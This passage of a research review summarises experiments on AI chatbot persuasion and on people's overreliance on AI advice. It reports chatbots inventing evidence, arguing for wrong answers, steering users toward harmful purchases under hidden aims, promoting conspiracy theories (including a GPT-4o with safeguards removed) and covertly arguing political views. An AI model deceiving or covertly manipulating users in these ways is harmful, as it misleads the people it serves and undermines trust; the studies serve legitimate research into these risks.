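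David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told Scientific American in *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that when a chatbot must keep producing claims, it runs out of good evidence and starts making things up. On this account, inaccuracy is a by-product of making many claims, and the falsehoods themselves do not make the chatbot more persuasive. Consistent with this, Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive. The test is weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

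The *Nature* team also found that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though it had told every chatbot to stick to facts. Waldron reports that Gordon Pennycook, another senior author, compared this with the repeated finding that social-media users on the right share more inaccurate information. Language models could have picked up the pattern from the human-written text they learn from, but neither study tested this.

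### Chatbots against expert humans

If chatbots persuade by supplying many claims quickly, they should be able to persuade people better than even very skilled humans can in text conversations, because no person can write that fast. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in a 2026 study of 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on attitudes, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals with either an AI or a human, and were not told which. The table gives each human group's effect compared with a neutral chat, and the AI's lead over that group, both in percentage points.

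| Human persuaders | Preparation and incentives | Humans' effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 | About 3 hours of practice, prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Chose the issues, about 8 hours of paid research, prizes of up to £1,000 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
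| 19 professional canvassers | 7 days' notice, £140 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The team estimated a separate effect for each of 275 people who had been persuaders in the first two experiments, and none exceeded the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters in two four-hour sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more checkable claims. The AI's lead over them, measured within the same experiment each time, narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from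 chance.

Making the AI write shorter messages more slowly worked much better. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

This is strong evidence that the AI's advantage came from saying more. Word for word, it was about as persuasive as a well-prepared debater, so special insight into human psychology isn't needed to explain the advantage. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation or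 felt understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

The experiment cannot fully separate the effects of speed, message length and number of claims, because limiting the AI changed all three at once. It also does not show why more claims persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possibilities: each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. In the first two cases, people could be weighing reasons, as rational persuasion requires. In the third, they are responding to the length of the list, and a chatbot could exploit that with claims that are worthless individually.

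Some features of the contest favoured the AI. Human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply, and the platform blocked copying and pasting, though a real campaigner can paste in prepared text. The persuaders were also talking to strangers, and friends or family doctors might do better. The AI's advantage may well be smaller in speech, because nobody can take in 300 spoken words in a second, but the study tested only text.

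Most of the effect also faded. The team surveyed participants from the attitude experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after they took part. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Because the AI's effect was still detectable after so long, it is unlikely to have come only from participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But the remaining effect is small, and a campaign that relied on one conversation months before an election would gain little. No participant had this kind of conversation every week, and repetition might make the effect last longer.

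### Why a meta-analysis found no difference

In December 2025, the same month as the more dramatic *Science* and *Nature* studies, a review of earlier work found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

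The 2026 results are well outside that range. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation (SD) of 25, leads of 4.6 to 8.2 points are about 0.18 to 0.33 SD. The conflict has three obvious explanations.

One possible reason for the difference is that the review's models were older. It covered research up to May 2025, and five of its 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The *Science* study found that larger models persuade better when their later training is the same, so the models' age probably explains part of the difference. But Hölbling and colleagues found no significant effect of model type when they examined it alone, and when they also accounted for topic and format, the GPT-3 family did better than GPT-4. That second result is probably weak evidence, because they estimated six quantities from 12 data points, and they themselves warn of overfitting.

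The format of the older studies is a better explanation. Seven of the 12 comparisons used single written messages, five of them under 200 words. A chatbot that persuades through the volume of its text loses that advantage when researchers hold it to a short message, roughly as it did under the speed and length limits in the 2026 study. In both cases the AI was about as persuasive as humans. When the reviewers accounted for all the factors together, single messages did much worse than conversations, although the warning about overfitting applies here too.

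The 2026 study also used stronger human opponents than the older studies did, which should have made the AI's lead smaller. But many of the humans in the older studies did not have to compete live, and being able to polish their work may have helped them. One study compared GPT-3's messages in favour of vaccination with those of a public health authority. Nearly half of the review's participants came from the work of Chen's team, who compared a chatbot with a video of a human advocate.

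The comparisons in the review also varied far more than chance would produce. Some favoured the AI and others favoured people, although the average was close to zero. The review is a reasonable summary of research on earlier models and mostly short messages. The 2026 experiments are much better evidence about long text conversations with current models, and they clearly favour the AI.

### From opinions to actions

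Campaigns usually want people to act, and changing their opinions may not be enough. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. A chatbot tried to persuade them to sign a real petition on a subject such as child poverty or electoral reform. To sign, people had to open a separate web page and enter their name and email address, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step. Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

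The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With only 15 data points, though, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

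The result for facts is more convincing because the researchers assigned the strategies at random. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion of a petition, but it was the worst of the eight strategies at getting them to sign it. Strategies that asked people to plan when and how they would act, or led them through a series of small commitments, did better. The most effective version of the chatbot could choose freely among all the strategies.

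A likely reason is that opinions and actions changed in different people. Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already supported it. Political scientists call changing people's opinions persuasion and getting supporters to act mobilisation. Studies that measure only opinions would miss mobilisation, which may be more useful to a campaign than persuasion.

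Hackenburg and colleagues also compared an AI with professional fundraisers. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each participant received a £1 bonus that they could keep or donate to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence and talking to the AI raised it by about 21. The AI again argued with facts, this time about what a donation would achieve. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

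Signing a petition and giving away part of a small windfall are real actions, but they involve little sacrifice. The experiments provide little evidence about whether a chatbot could get someone to change their vote, refuse a vaccine or give away a month's salary.

### Chatbots that mislead

Most experiments so far have used questions on which reasonable people disagree. To test whether people can tell good arguments from bad ones, researchers need questions with a right answer.

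In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants for correct answers to a quiz of ten two-option questions. Some participants took the quiz alone, and others took it while chatting with a persuader, either a person with a financial incentive or the chatbot Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. They had warned participants that the advice might not be helpful.

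| Quiz condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% |
| Human arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Human arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

Claude affected people's accuracy more than human persuaders did, both when it argued for the truth and when it misled. Its truthful arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 points and its misleading ones lowered it by 15.1. The drop was larger because people had more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. Relative to the number of answers they could change, truthful arguments were considerably more effective. They removed about 41% of the errors people would have made alone, while misleading arguments spoiled about 22% of the answers people would have got right.

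People also became warier of Claude as the quiz went on. At the first question, it was about 13 points more likely than a human to persuade people to choose its answer, but the gap shrank by about a point with each question. The decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After a participant had remained at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude was arguing against, the rate at which they went along with it fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. There was no comparable fall with human persuaders. The team had not planned this analysis, but it seems that people who caught Claude in an error on something they knew trusted it less on later questions. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 found a similar decline. Overall, that model was not significantly more persuasive than humans, although it was better than they were at misleading people.

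#### Hidden aims

In the quiz, participants knew that someone might be trying to mislead them. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, 233 people asked a chatbot for advice on imagined financial or emotional problems without knowing that some of the chatbots had a hidden aim. In the financial scenarios, the aim was to steer them toward a particular bad purchase. People moved toward a harmful option in about 60% of cases with a manipulative chatbot, compared with about 30% with a neutral one. (The paper gives the neutral figure as 28.3% in one place and 35.8% in another.)

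Most people who used a manipulative chatbot still called it helpful, including 87% of those in one of the financial groups, where only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. In another group, the researchers also gave the chatbot a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. It led no more people to harmful choices than the chatbot that had only the hidden aim, and twice as many people noticed something wrong with its financial advice. An operator would therefore not need much expertise to manipulate users this way. The choices were hypothetical, however, and some participants might have looked up the product if they had been spending their own money.

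#### Conspiracy theories

Conversations with a chatbot can lower belief in conspiracy theories, and early results showing this were a hopeful sign that AI persuasion might favour the truth. In one experiment, which Waldron describes, the chatbot's arguments worked even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. The arguments themselves therefore seem to have persuaded people, without any need for deference to AI.

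Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether chatbots can both strengthen and weaken belief in conspiracy theories. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued either against the theory or for it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief fell by 12.1 points on average when the chatbot argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced almost the same results, and it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where researchers told it to.

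So when the chatbot was free to invent evidence, arguing for the truth was no more persuasive on average. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative, and its arguments as stronger. Large shifts in belief were more common, however, when the chatbot argued against a theory. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of people in that case, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. After a second conversation in which people learned that the AI had misled them and saw its false claims corrected, their belief fell below where it had started.

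In a third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The chatbot still lowered belief in a theory about as much as before, by 11.0 points, but when it argued in favour, belief rose by only 4.6 points. In those conversations, 5.9% of claims were plainly false, compared with 22.8% for the same model without the instruction. This suggests that much of the earlier rise in belief depended on false evidence. But a person who wants to spread a conspiracy theory would leave the instruction out, so it protects people only if the company that runs the model builds it in. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

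These results suggest that people are neither simply gullible nor simply vigilant. Quiz-takers resisted false claims about things they knew, but someone who hears an invented detail about a secret government programme has nothing to check it against. In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to the participant's sense that the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). That fits Kubsch's point about the limits of people's own knowledge.

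### Who is more easily moved

How well chatbots persuade people also varies with how much those people know. In the *Nature* study, the people who knew least about politics were the easiest to persuade, according to Scientific American. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

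People who begin by disagreeing usually move further than people who already agree, partly because they have more room to move on the scale. Someone who rates a policy at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points, while someone at 20 can rise by 80. But 48% of opponents ended up supporting a policy after talking to an AI, which suggests that room on the scale isn't the whole explanation, at least for policies that few people tie to their identity.

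There is much less evidence on personality. In Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to move toward a harmful choice. People who were unemployed or trusted AI more also tended to do so, but neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 233 people and many traits, one or two such links could easily be due to chance.

No group has turned out to be immune to AI persuasion. When Hackenburg's team divided participants into 49 overlapping groups by age, politics, personality and other traits, the AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of them. Jillian Fisher, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Science News that in her own work people who were more familiar with AI were less susceptible to it, possibly because they expect it to make mistakes. This does not show that the knowledge itself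 protects them, because people who know a lot about AI also differ from others in many other ways.

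## Experiments on whether people check AI advice

In most persuasion experiments, researchers tell a chatbot to change people's minds. People who use chatbots in ordinary life usually just want an answer. Even if no one is trying to persuade them, they can be misled if they don't notice that the answer is wrong. Several teams have tested whether people notice by secretly controlling how often the AI is right. Participants often followed wrong advice, but in some of the experiments they had little reason to suspect it was wrong.

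### Advice from machines before chatbots

Psychologists studied advice from machines long before chatbots existed, and their results seemed to conflict. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described *automation bias*, in which people rely on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves, so they may miss a problem the aid did not flag or follow its recommendation despite evidence against it. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported roughly the opposite, *algorithm aversion*, in which people who saw an algorithm make mistakes avoided it when they should have used it. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found *algorithm appreciation*, a preference for an algorithm's judgment over a person's.

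Studies of robots are just as mixed. In a 2016 experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology, Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a fire with alarms and artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed a robot guide, although half of them had just seen it navigate badly. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, people who received advice from a robot often questioned its moral understanding, and none wrote that they had followed it blindly. However, people's explanations of their own choices are weak evidence of why they made them, because someone who obeys a machine may still give a reason of their own afterwards.

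Differences in what people had seen the machine do explain some of the conflict. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, point out that aversion tends to follow an error that people have seen, while appreciation is common in structured tasks. The subject also matters. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people at first preferred the AI's advice on only 27% of ethical dilemmas, compared with 53.7% when they did not know which advice came from an AI. Evidence that the advice was good removed much of this aversion, raising the figure from 27% to 47%.

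If people base their trust in advice on experience, they need to be able to see whether past advice was right. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, give the example of a washing machine that predicts when it will finish. Its owner soon learns how far to trust the prediction by seeing when the machine stops. People often can't check a chatbot's answer about history or medicine in this way, and Lack and colleagues argue that the chatbot's humanlike language encourages them to accept it anyway. They ran no experiment, but others have tested the effects of being able to check advice and of humanlike language.

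### Puzzles and cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

The three experiments had 1,372 participants, most of whom could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as often as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation. Participants could then enter any answer they wanted. In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, those with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles.

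| Puzzle | Followed the chatbot, if they consulted it | Correct answers, whether or not they consulted it |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot available | – | 45.8% |
| Chatbot gave the right answer | 92.7% | 71.0% |
| Chatbot gave the wrong answer | 79.8% | 31.5% |

Accuracy therefore rose by 25 points when the chatbot was right and fell by about 15 when it was wrong. Average confidence rose from 65 to 77 out of 100 among people who had the chatbot, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

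Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2, and Shaw and Nave propose that AI now acts as a System 3. The experiments are good evidence that people's accuracy follows the chatbot's, but much weaker evidence for the larger theory, since the same results would appear if people treated the chatbot like a knowledgeable friend.

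The measure of surrender can also overcount. Across the three experiments combined, people who consulted a chatbot that was wrong gave its answer 73.2% of the time, and Shaw and Nave classified all of these cases as surrender. But the chatbot gave the wrong answer that already tempts people. Someone who had settled on 10 cents before seeing the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered. So would someone who thought hard about the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of harm, because random assignment accounts for errors that people would have made anyway.

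#### Time pressure and rewards

In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds for each puzzle, which reduced their accuracy whether or not they used the chatbot. Under this time limit, people who consulted the chatbot at least twice scored 71.3% when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Those who worked without it scored 32.6%.

The third experiment tested whether rewards and feedback would make people check the chatbot's answers more carefully. Half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had not simply become suspicious of all its answers. Because the same people received both rewards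 and feedback, the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

This result is encouraging, but less so when compared with scores on a puzzle that each participant did without the chatbot. Rewards and feedback raised accuracy on that puzzle too, from 42.4% to 64.2%. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy was 30.7% without rewards and feedback and 45.5% with them. Wrong advice therefore reduced people's accuracy by a similar proportion relative to their accuracy alone, about 28% without rewards and feedback and 29% with them. These estimates are rough because each person did only one puzzle alone, but they suggest that motivated people rejected more wrong advice largely because they were reasoning better in general.

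### Giving up "I don't know"

The puzzles required an answer, but in life people can decline to give one, and often should. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to an AI affects how willing people are to do so. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. Few people remember such details, and few have written about them online, so the small model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always gave a made-up answer. Participants could leave any answer blank or write that they didn't know.

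The table gives the results for people who earned nothing extra for accuracy. In the first four experiments, they chose whether to ask the AI. In the last one, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Participants, including those with rewards | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
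| Prerecorded AI answers | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Confidence rated after each question | 812 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Reminders of any reward at each question | 843 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI answer shown automatically | 853 | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

Confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100 in the experiment that measured it, while correct answers fell from 28% to 10% and wrong answers rose from about 55% to 89%. Slightly less than half of the increase in wrong answers came from people who would otherwise have admitted that they didn't know, and the rest came from people who would have answered correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues find this second group striking because people usually give advice too little weight. In earlier research with human advisers, people typically moved only about a third of the way toward the adviser's estimate.

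In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They asked for the AI's advice a little less often and gave more right answers than people with no money at stake. In the later two of these experiments, they also declined more questions, but always far fewer than people without AI. In the experiment with reminders, people with money at stake declined 41% of the questions when they had no AI and 8% when they had it.

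For participants who also rated their confidence, the published averages imply a loss of about 8 cents over six questions without AI advice and about 38 cents with it. Declining every question would have cost nothing. The sums are tiny, though, and someone facing a large loss might behave differently.

Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they argue that, because the advice was wrong, following it could not be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. Whether delegation is sensible depends on what the person knows at the time, and participants could not have known that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. When the team tried some leading models on the same questions, they all failed on the hardest one but often got the others right, so someone used to those models might reasonably have expected a correct answer. People who have just received a plausible answer can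 also be expected to leave fewer blanks than people with nothing to go on.

### Learning from the adviser's mistakes

A fairer test of judgment gives people evidence that their adviser is unreliable and records whether they use it. Jones, Wong and colleagues ran four experiments of this kind in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Each participant first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, one at a time, and could change their answers. The instructions warned them that the adviser might not always be correct.

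In the first four conversations, the AI established a track record by always arguing for the right answer in some groups and for the wrong answer in others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback.

The first two experiments used a final question that the participant had been unsure about, and the AI's answer was right about half the time. The third used a question that the participant had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%, so the AI was always wrong.

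| Final question | AI's record in the first four conversations | Followed the AI, with feedback | Followed the AI, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Participant unsure | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Participant confidently right | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Participant confidently right | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

People distinguished clearly between good and bad advisers only when they got feedback. Without feedback, the 48% for the bad adviser was higher than the 38% for the good one, but the difference could easily be chance. The third experiment randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so its comparison is stronger than the one between the first two experiments.

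On that final question, the model's advice supported a false answer, and 67% of the people who had been confident and correct changed their minds. The model's good record, confirmed by feedback, seems to have made them easier to mislead when it was wrong. This would be a problem with any adviser that is nearly always right.

#### Noticing an error without acting on it

People without feedback noticed some of the AI's errors. In the third experiment's early conversations, where participants had been confident of their answers, those without feedback accepted 81% of the AI's true answers and 48% of its false ones when it disagreed with them. But rejecting a false answer did not make them warier of the AI in the final conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is bad.

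The quiz-takers in Liu and colleagues' study did become somewhat warier after noticing an error by Claude, but they had money at stake and twice as many questions to learn from. Neither result suggests that people learn quickly from errors they have to find themselves.

Even people who recognise a bad adviser may not resist it. In the first experiment, participants who had learned that the AI was wrong four times in a row rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% still switched to its answer on the final question. Jones and colleagues calculate that about 40% would have switched by chance, because people were nearly guessing on these questions. Participants also couldn't tell whether the AI had made honest mistakes or was following instructions to mislead them. The distinction matters because an adviser that makes random mistakes is safer than one that misleads people deliberately.

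#### Deference or argument?

In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line message from "The LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct. On the final question, 17% of them switched to its answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation with the AI. If people were only deferring to AI, the one-line message should have worked almost as well. Most of the effect seems to have come from what the AI said in conversation, so the result is closer to those of the persuasion experiments than the word "trust" suggests.

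The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the humans 65%. Nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with an AI guessed correctly. The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, and they often had to argue against their own answer. The result shows that GPT-5 is better than an ordinary member of the public at arguing about physics puzzles. It doesn't show that people prefer advice because it comes from an AI, and a comparison with physics teachers might have turned out differently.

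A good record also helped AI advisers much more than human ones. In the final conversation, participants agreed with 90% of AI advisers that had always been right and 55% of those that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisers often explained even right answers badly, so participants gave them little credit for being right.

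### Moral advice

Moral questions seldom have an answer that researchers can mark as correct, so Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, looked instead for two signs of deference. If people are deferring, advice should move them more when they think highly of the adviser, and a bare recommendation should move them as much as one with good reasons.

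Participants considered everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others. In the first study, everyone read advice written by a language model, but some believed it came from a human philosopher. They rated the philosopher as more trustworthy, yet the advice changed their judgments equally whichever source they believed it had. In the second, participants used a real chatbot that gave either sensible advice or inappropriate, rambling advice before the main test. The quality of that earlier advice did not affect how persuasive the chatbot was in the main test. In the third, the chatbot supported its recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, but absurd reasons seemed to make participants less likely to accept the recommendation.

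The two signs therefore conflict. People ignored the adviser's reputation, which is evidence against deference, but they also ignored whether the advice came with good reasons, which is evidence for it. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each reply separately and accept it if it seems good enough. That explanation fits all three studies, but so does a less worrying one. In a familiar dilemma, most people can work out for themselves the reasons for helping a friend, so a bare recommendation may be enough to make them reconsider. The finding about absurd reasons is the clearest evidence that people read the advice at all, but it comes from an easy test, since the reasons were designed to be absurd.

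People express more distrust of AI moral advice than their behaviour shows. The University of Kent's *People's trust in AI systems to make moral decisions* describes an earlier study in which participants trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, even when the advice was identical. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future. But in the experiments by Landes and colleagues, lower trust did not make the advice less effective, so a survey that asked only about trust would make people seem better protected than they are.

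People may be more careful when they hand over a decision than when they ask for an opinion. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, offered 121 people a choice of three AI advisers on dilemmas such as whether to leave a stable job. The most popular adviser, with 40% of choices, argued from the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. This suggests that many people wanted something to think about, not just agreement. When asked which adviser they would use in new tasks, participants refused all three 12% of the time if the AI would only be consulted and 38% of the time if it would act on their behalf. However, the tasks were imagined, so participants who refused help did not have to do the work themselves.

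### Who is prone to overreliance

The most consistent finding is that people who like to think things through are better at resisting wrong advice. Psychologists call this trait *need for cognition* and measure it by asking people whether they enjoy mental effort. Shaw and Nave found that people who scored higher on it were less affected by whether the chatbot was right or wrong. In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI's success rate was about 4 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of need for cognition. That difference is small, but both teams found a similar pattern using different tasks and chatbots.

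Shaw and Nave also found that people with higher scores on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, and people who trusted AI more followed more of them. The link with trust was the strongest of all, but participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so some may have reported trusting AI because they had just relied on it. Showing that trust causes overreliance would require an experiment that raises or lowers trust beforehand.

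Jones and colleagues asked participants how much they knew about physics, logic and probability. Those who claimed more knowledge got more questions right at first, but the AI changed their minds just as easily. Only 3% described themselves as advanced, so the study provides little evidence about real experts. Participants were harder to persuade when they were confident in a particular answer. Among those who were initially right, the AI's estimated success rate was 82% for people who were 50% confident and 60% for people who were 90% confident.

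Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, however. About 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, because the researchers had chosen questions that mislead people. Advising participants to trust themselves would have preserved almost as many wrong answers as right ones.

People also checked more when money depended on the answer and less when they were short of time. Participants in most of these experiments were students or paid online volunteers answering questions that had no bearing on their lives. They may have taken less care than they would when choosing a mortgage, although they also had fewer distractions than most people do at work.

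### Were the participants being unreasonable?

A critic could accept the results of these experiments but deny that they show poor judgment. Following a source that is usually right is sensible, because checking takes time and often adds errors. The researchers took a tool that people knew as reliable, secretly made it unreliable, and then recorded that people relied on it. The critic would say that this reliance was not careless, because the researchers had hidden the change.

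The objection is strong against the first puzzle experiment. Wharton Executive Education (2026), summarising the work of its own school's researchers, concluded that "the danger wasn't AI. It was deference to AI." But participants with the chatbot did better on average than those without it, even though it was wrong half the time: about 51% compared with 46%. If *p* is the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right, and people use it as they did in the experiment, their expected accuracy is:

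71.0 × *p* + 31.5 × (1 − *p*)

When *p* is above about 0.36, this is higher than the 45.8% that people scored alone. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, accuracy would be about 69%. On these puzzles, following the chatbot was a good policy, though it sometimes produced a wrong answer. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the experiments were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon" and not a full picture of how people use AI.

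The objection also weakens the fall in "I don't know" answers and the rise in confidence as evidence of poor judgment, since people who believe they have consulted a reliable source should be more confident. Both are still evidence of a practical danger. When an AI is wrong on a subject its users know little about, few of them will say they don't know, and other people won't be able to tell from their confidence that they are wrong.

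The objection is weaker where people had evidence that the AI was unreliable. In the third puzzle experiment, participants with rewards and feedback could see how often they were wrong, and they still followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers. They scored 63.3% with the chatbot available and 64.2% on the puzzle they did alone. The chatbot gave them no overall benefit because its wrong answers cancelled out the gains from its right ones. More careful users would have kept more of those gains, though with only seven puzzles, participants had little time to learn.

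The best evidence of unreasonable trust is the 61% of participants who ended up agreeing with an AI after learning that it had been wrong four times out of four. By then, they had no reason to think it was usually reliable. But they were unsure of their own answers, and some may have found the AI's new argument convincing on its merits. When people had both feedback and a correct answer they were confident in, only 21% followed the AI, which was not clearly more than chance. So evidence does affect whether people follow AI, but they often need both clear feedback and prior knowledge to resist it.

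The finding that people can't tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback also holds up, though this may not be their fault, since they have little to check an answer against on an unfamiliar subject. If people can't judge how good an adviser is by talking to it, their continued trust in a chatbot is poor evidence that it deserves that trust.

None of these experiments tested an AI that is almost always right, which is the case the objection is about. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge this gap and cite older research on automation in which people checked less as their trust grew. Each rare error might then be more likely to go unnoticed, even while people benefit overall. Measuring this would take much longer experiments, because if a chatbot were wrong 2% of the time, only about one person in eight would see an error in a session of seven puzzles.

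## Trials of chatbots in everyday use

In most experiments on persuasion and advice, researchers chose the subject of the conversation and measured its effect within minutes. In everyday use, people choose the subject themselves and may use the same chatbot daily for years. A chatbot that can argue persuasively about tax policy may have few chances to do so when people ask it for recipes, but daily use might build trust that a single session cannot. Several teams have now studied this by following people for days or weeks. Covert political persuasion had very little effect when people used a chatbot for their own purposes. Some forms of attachment to chatbots grew over time, but there is hardly any evidence on whether people also become easier to mislead.

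### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The most realistic test of chatbot persuasion so far comes from Velez, Nikolovski and colleagues (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and a phone app, and emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to find users. People who already used another chatbot could bring a summary of their preferences with them. The trial then ran as follows:

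1. For four weeks, participants used the service for tasks such as planning trips and checking facts, so that they would get used to it.
2. The researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the government to everyone. The other two groups had the same chatbot without those instructions.
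3. At the end, participants answered three questions about UBI.
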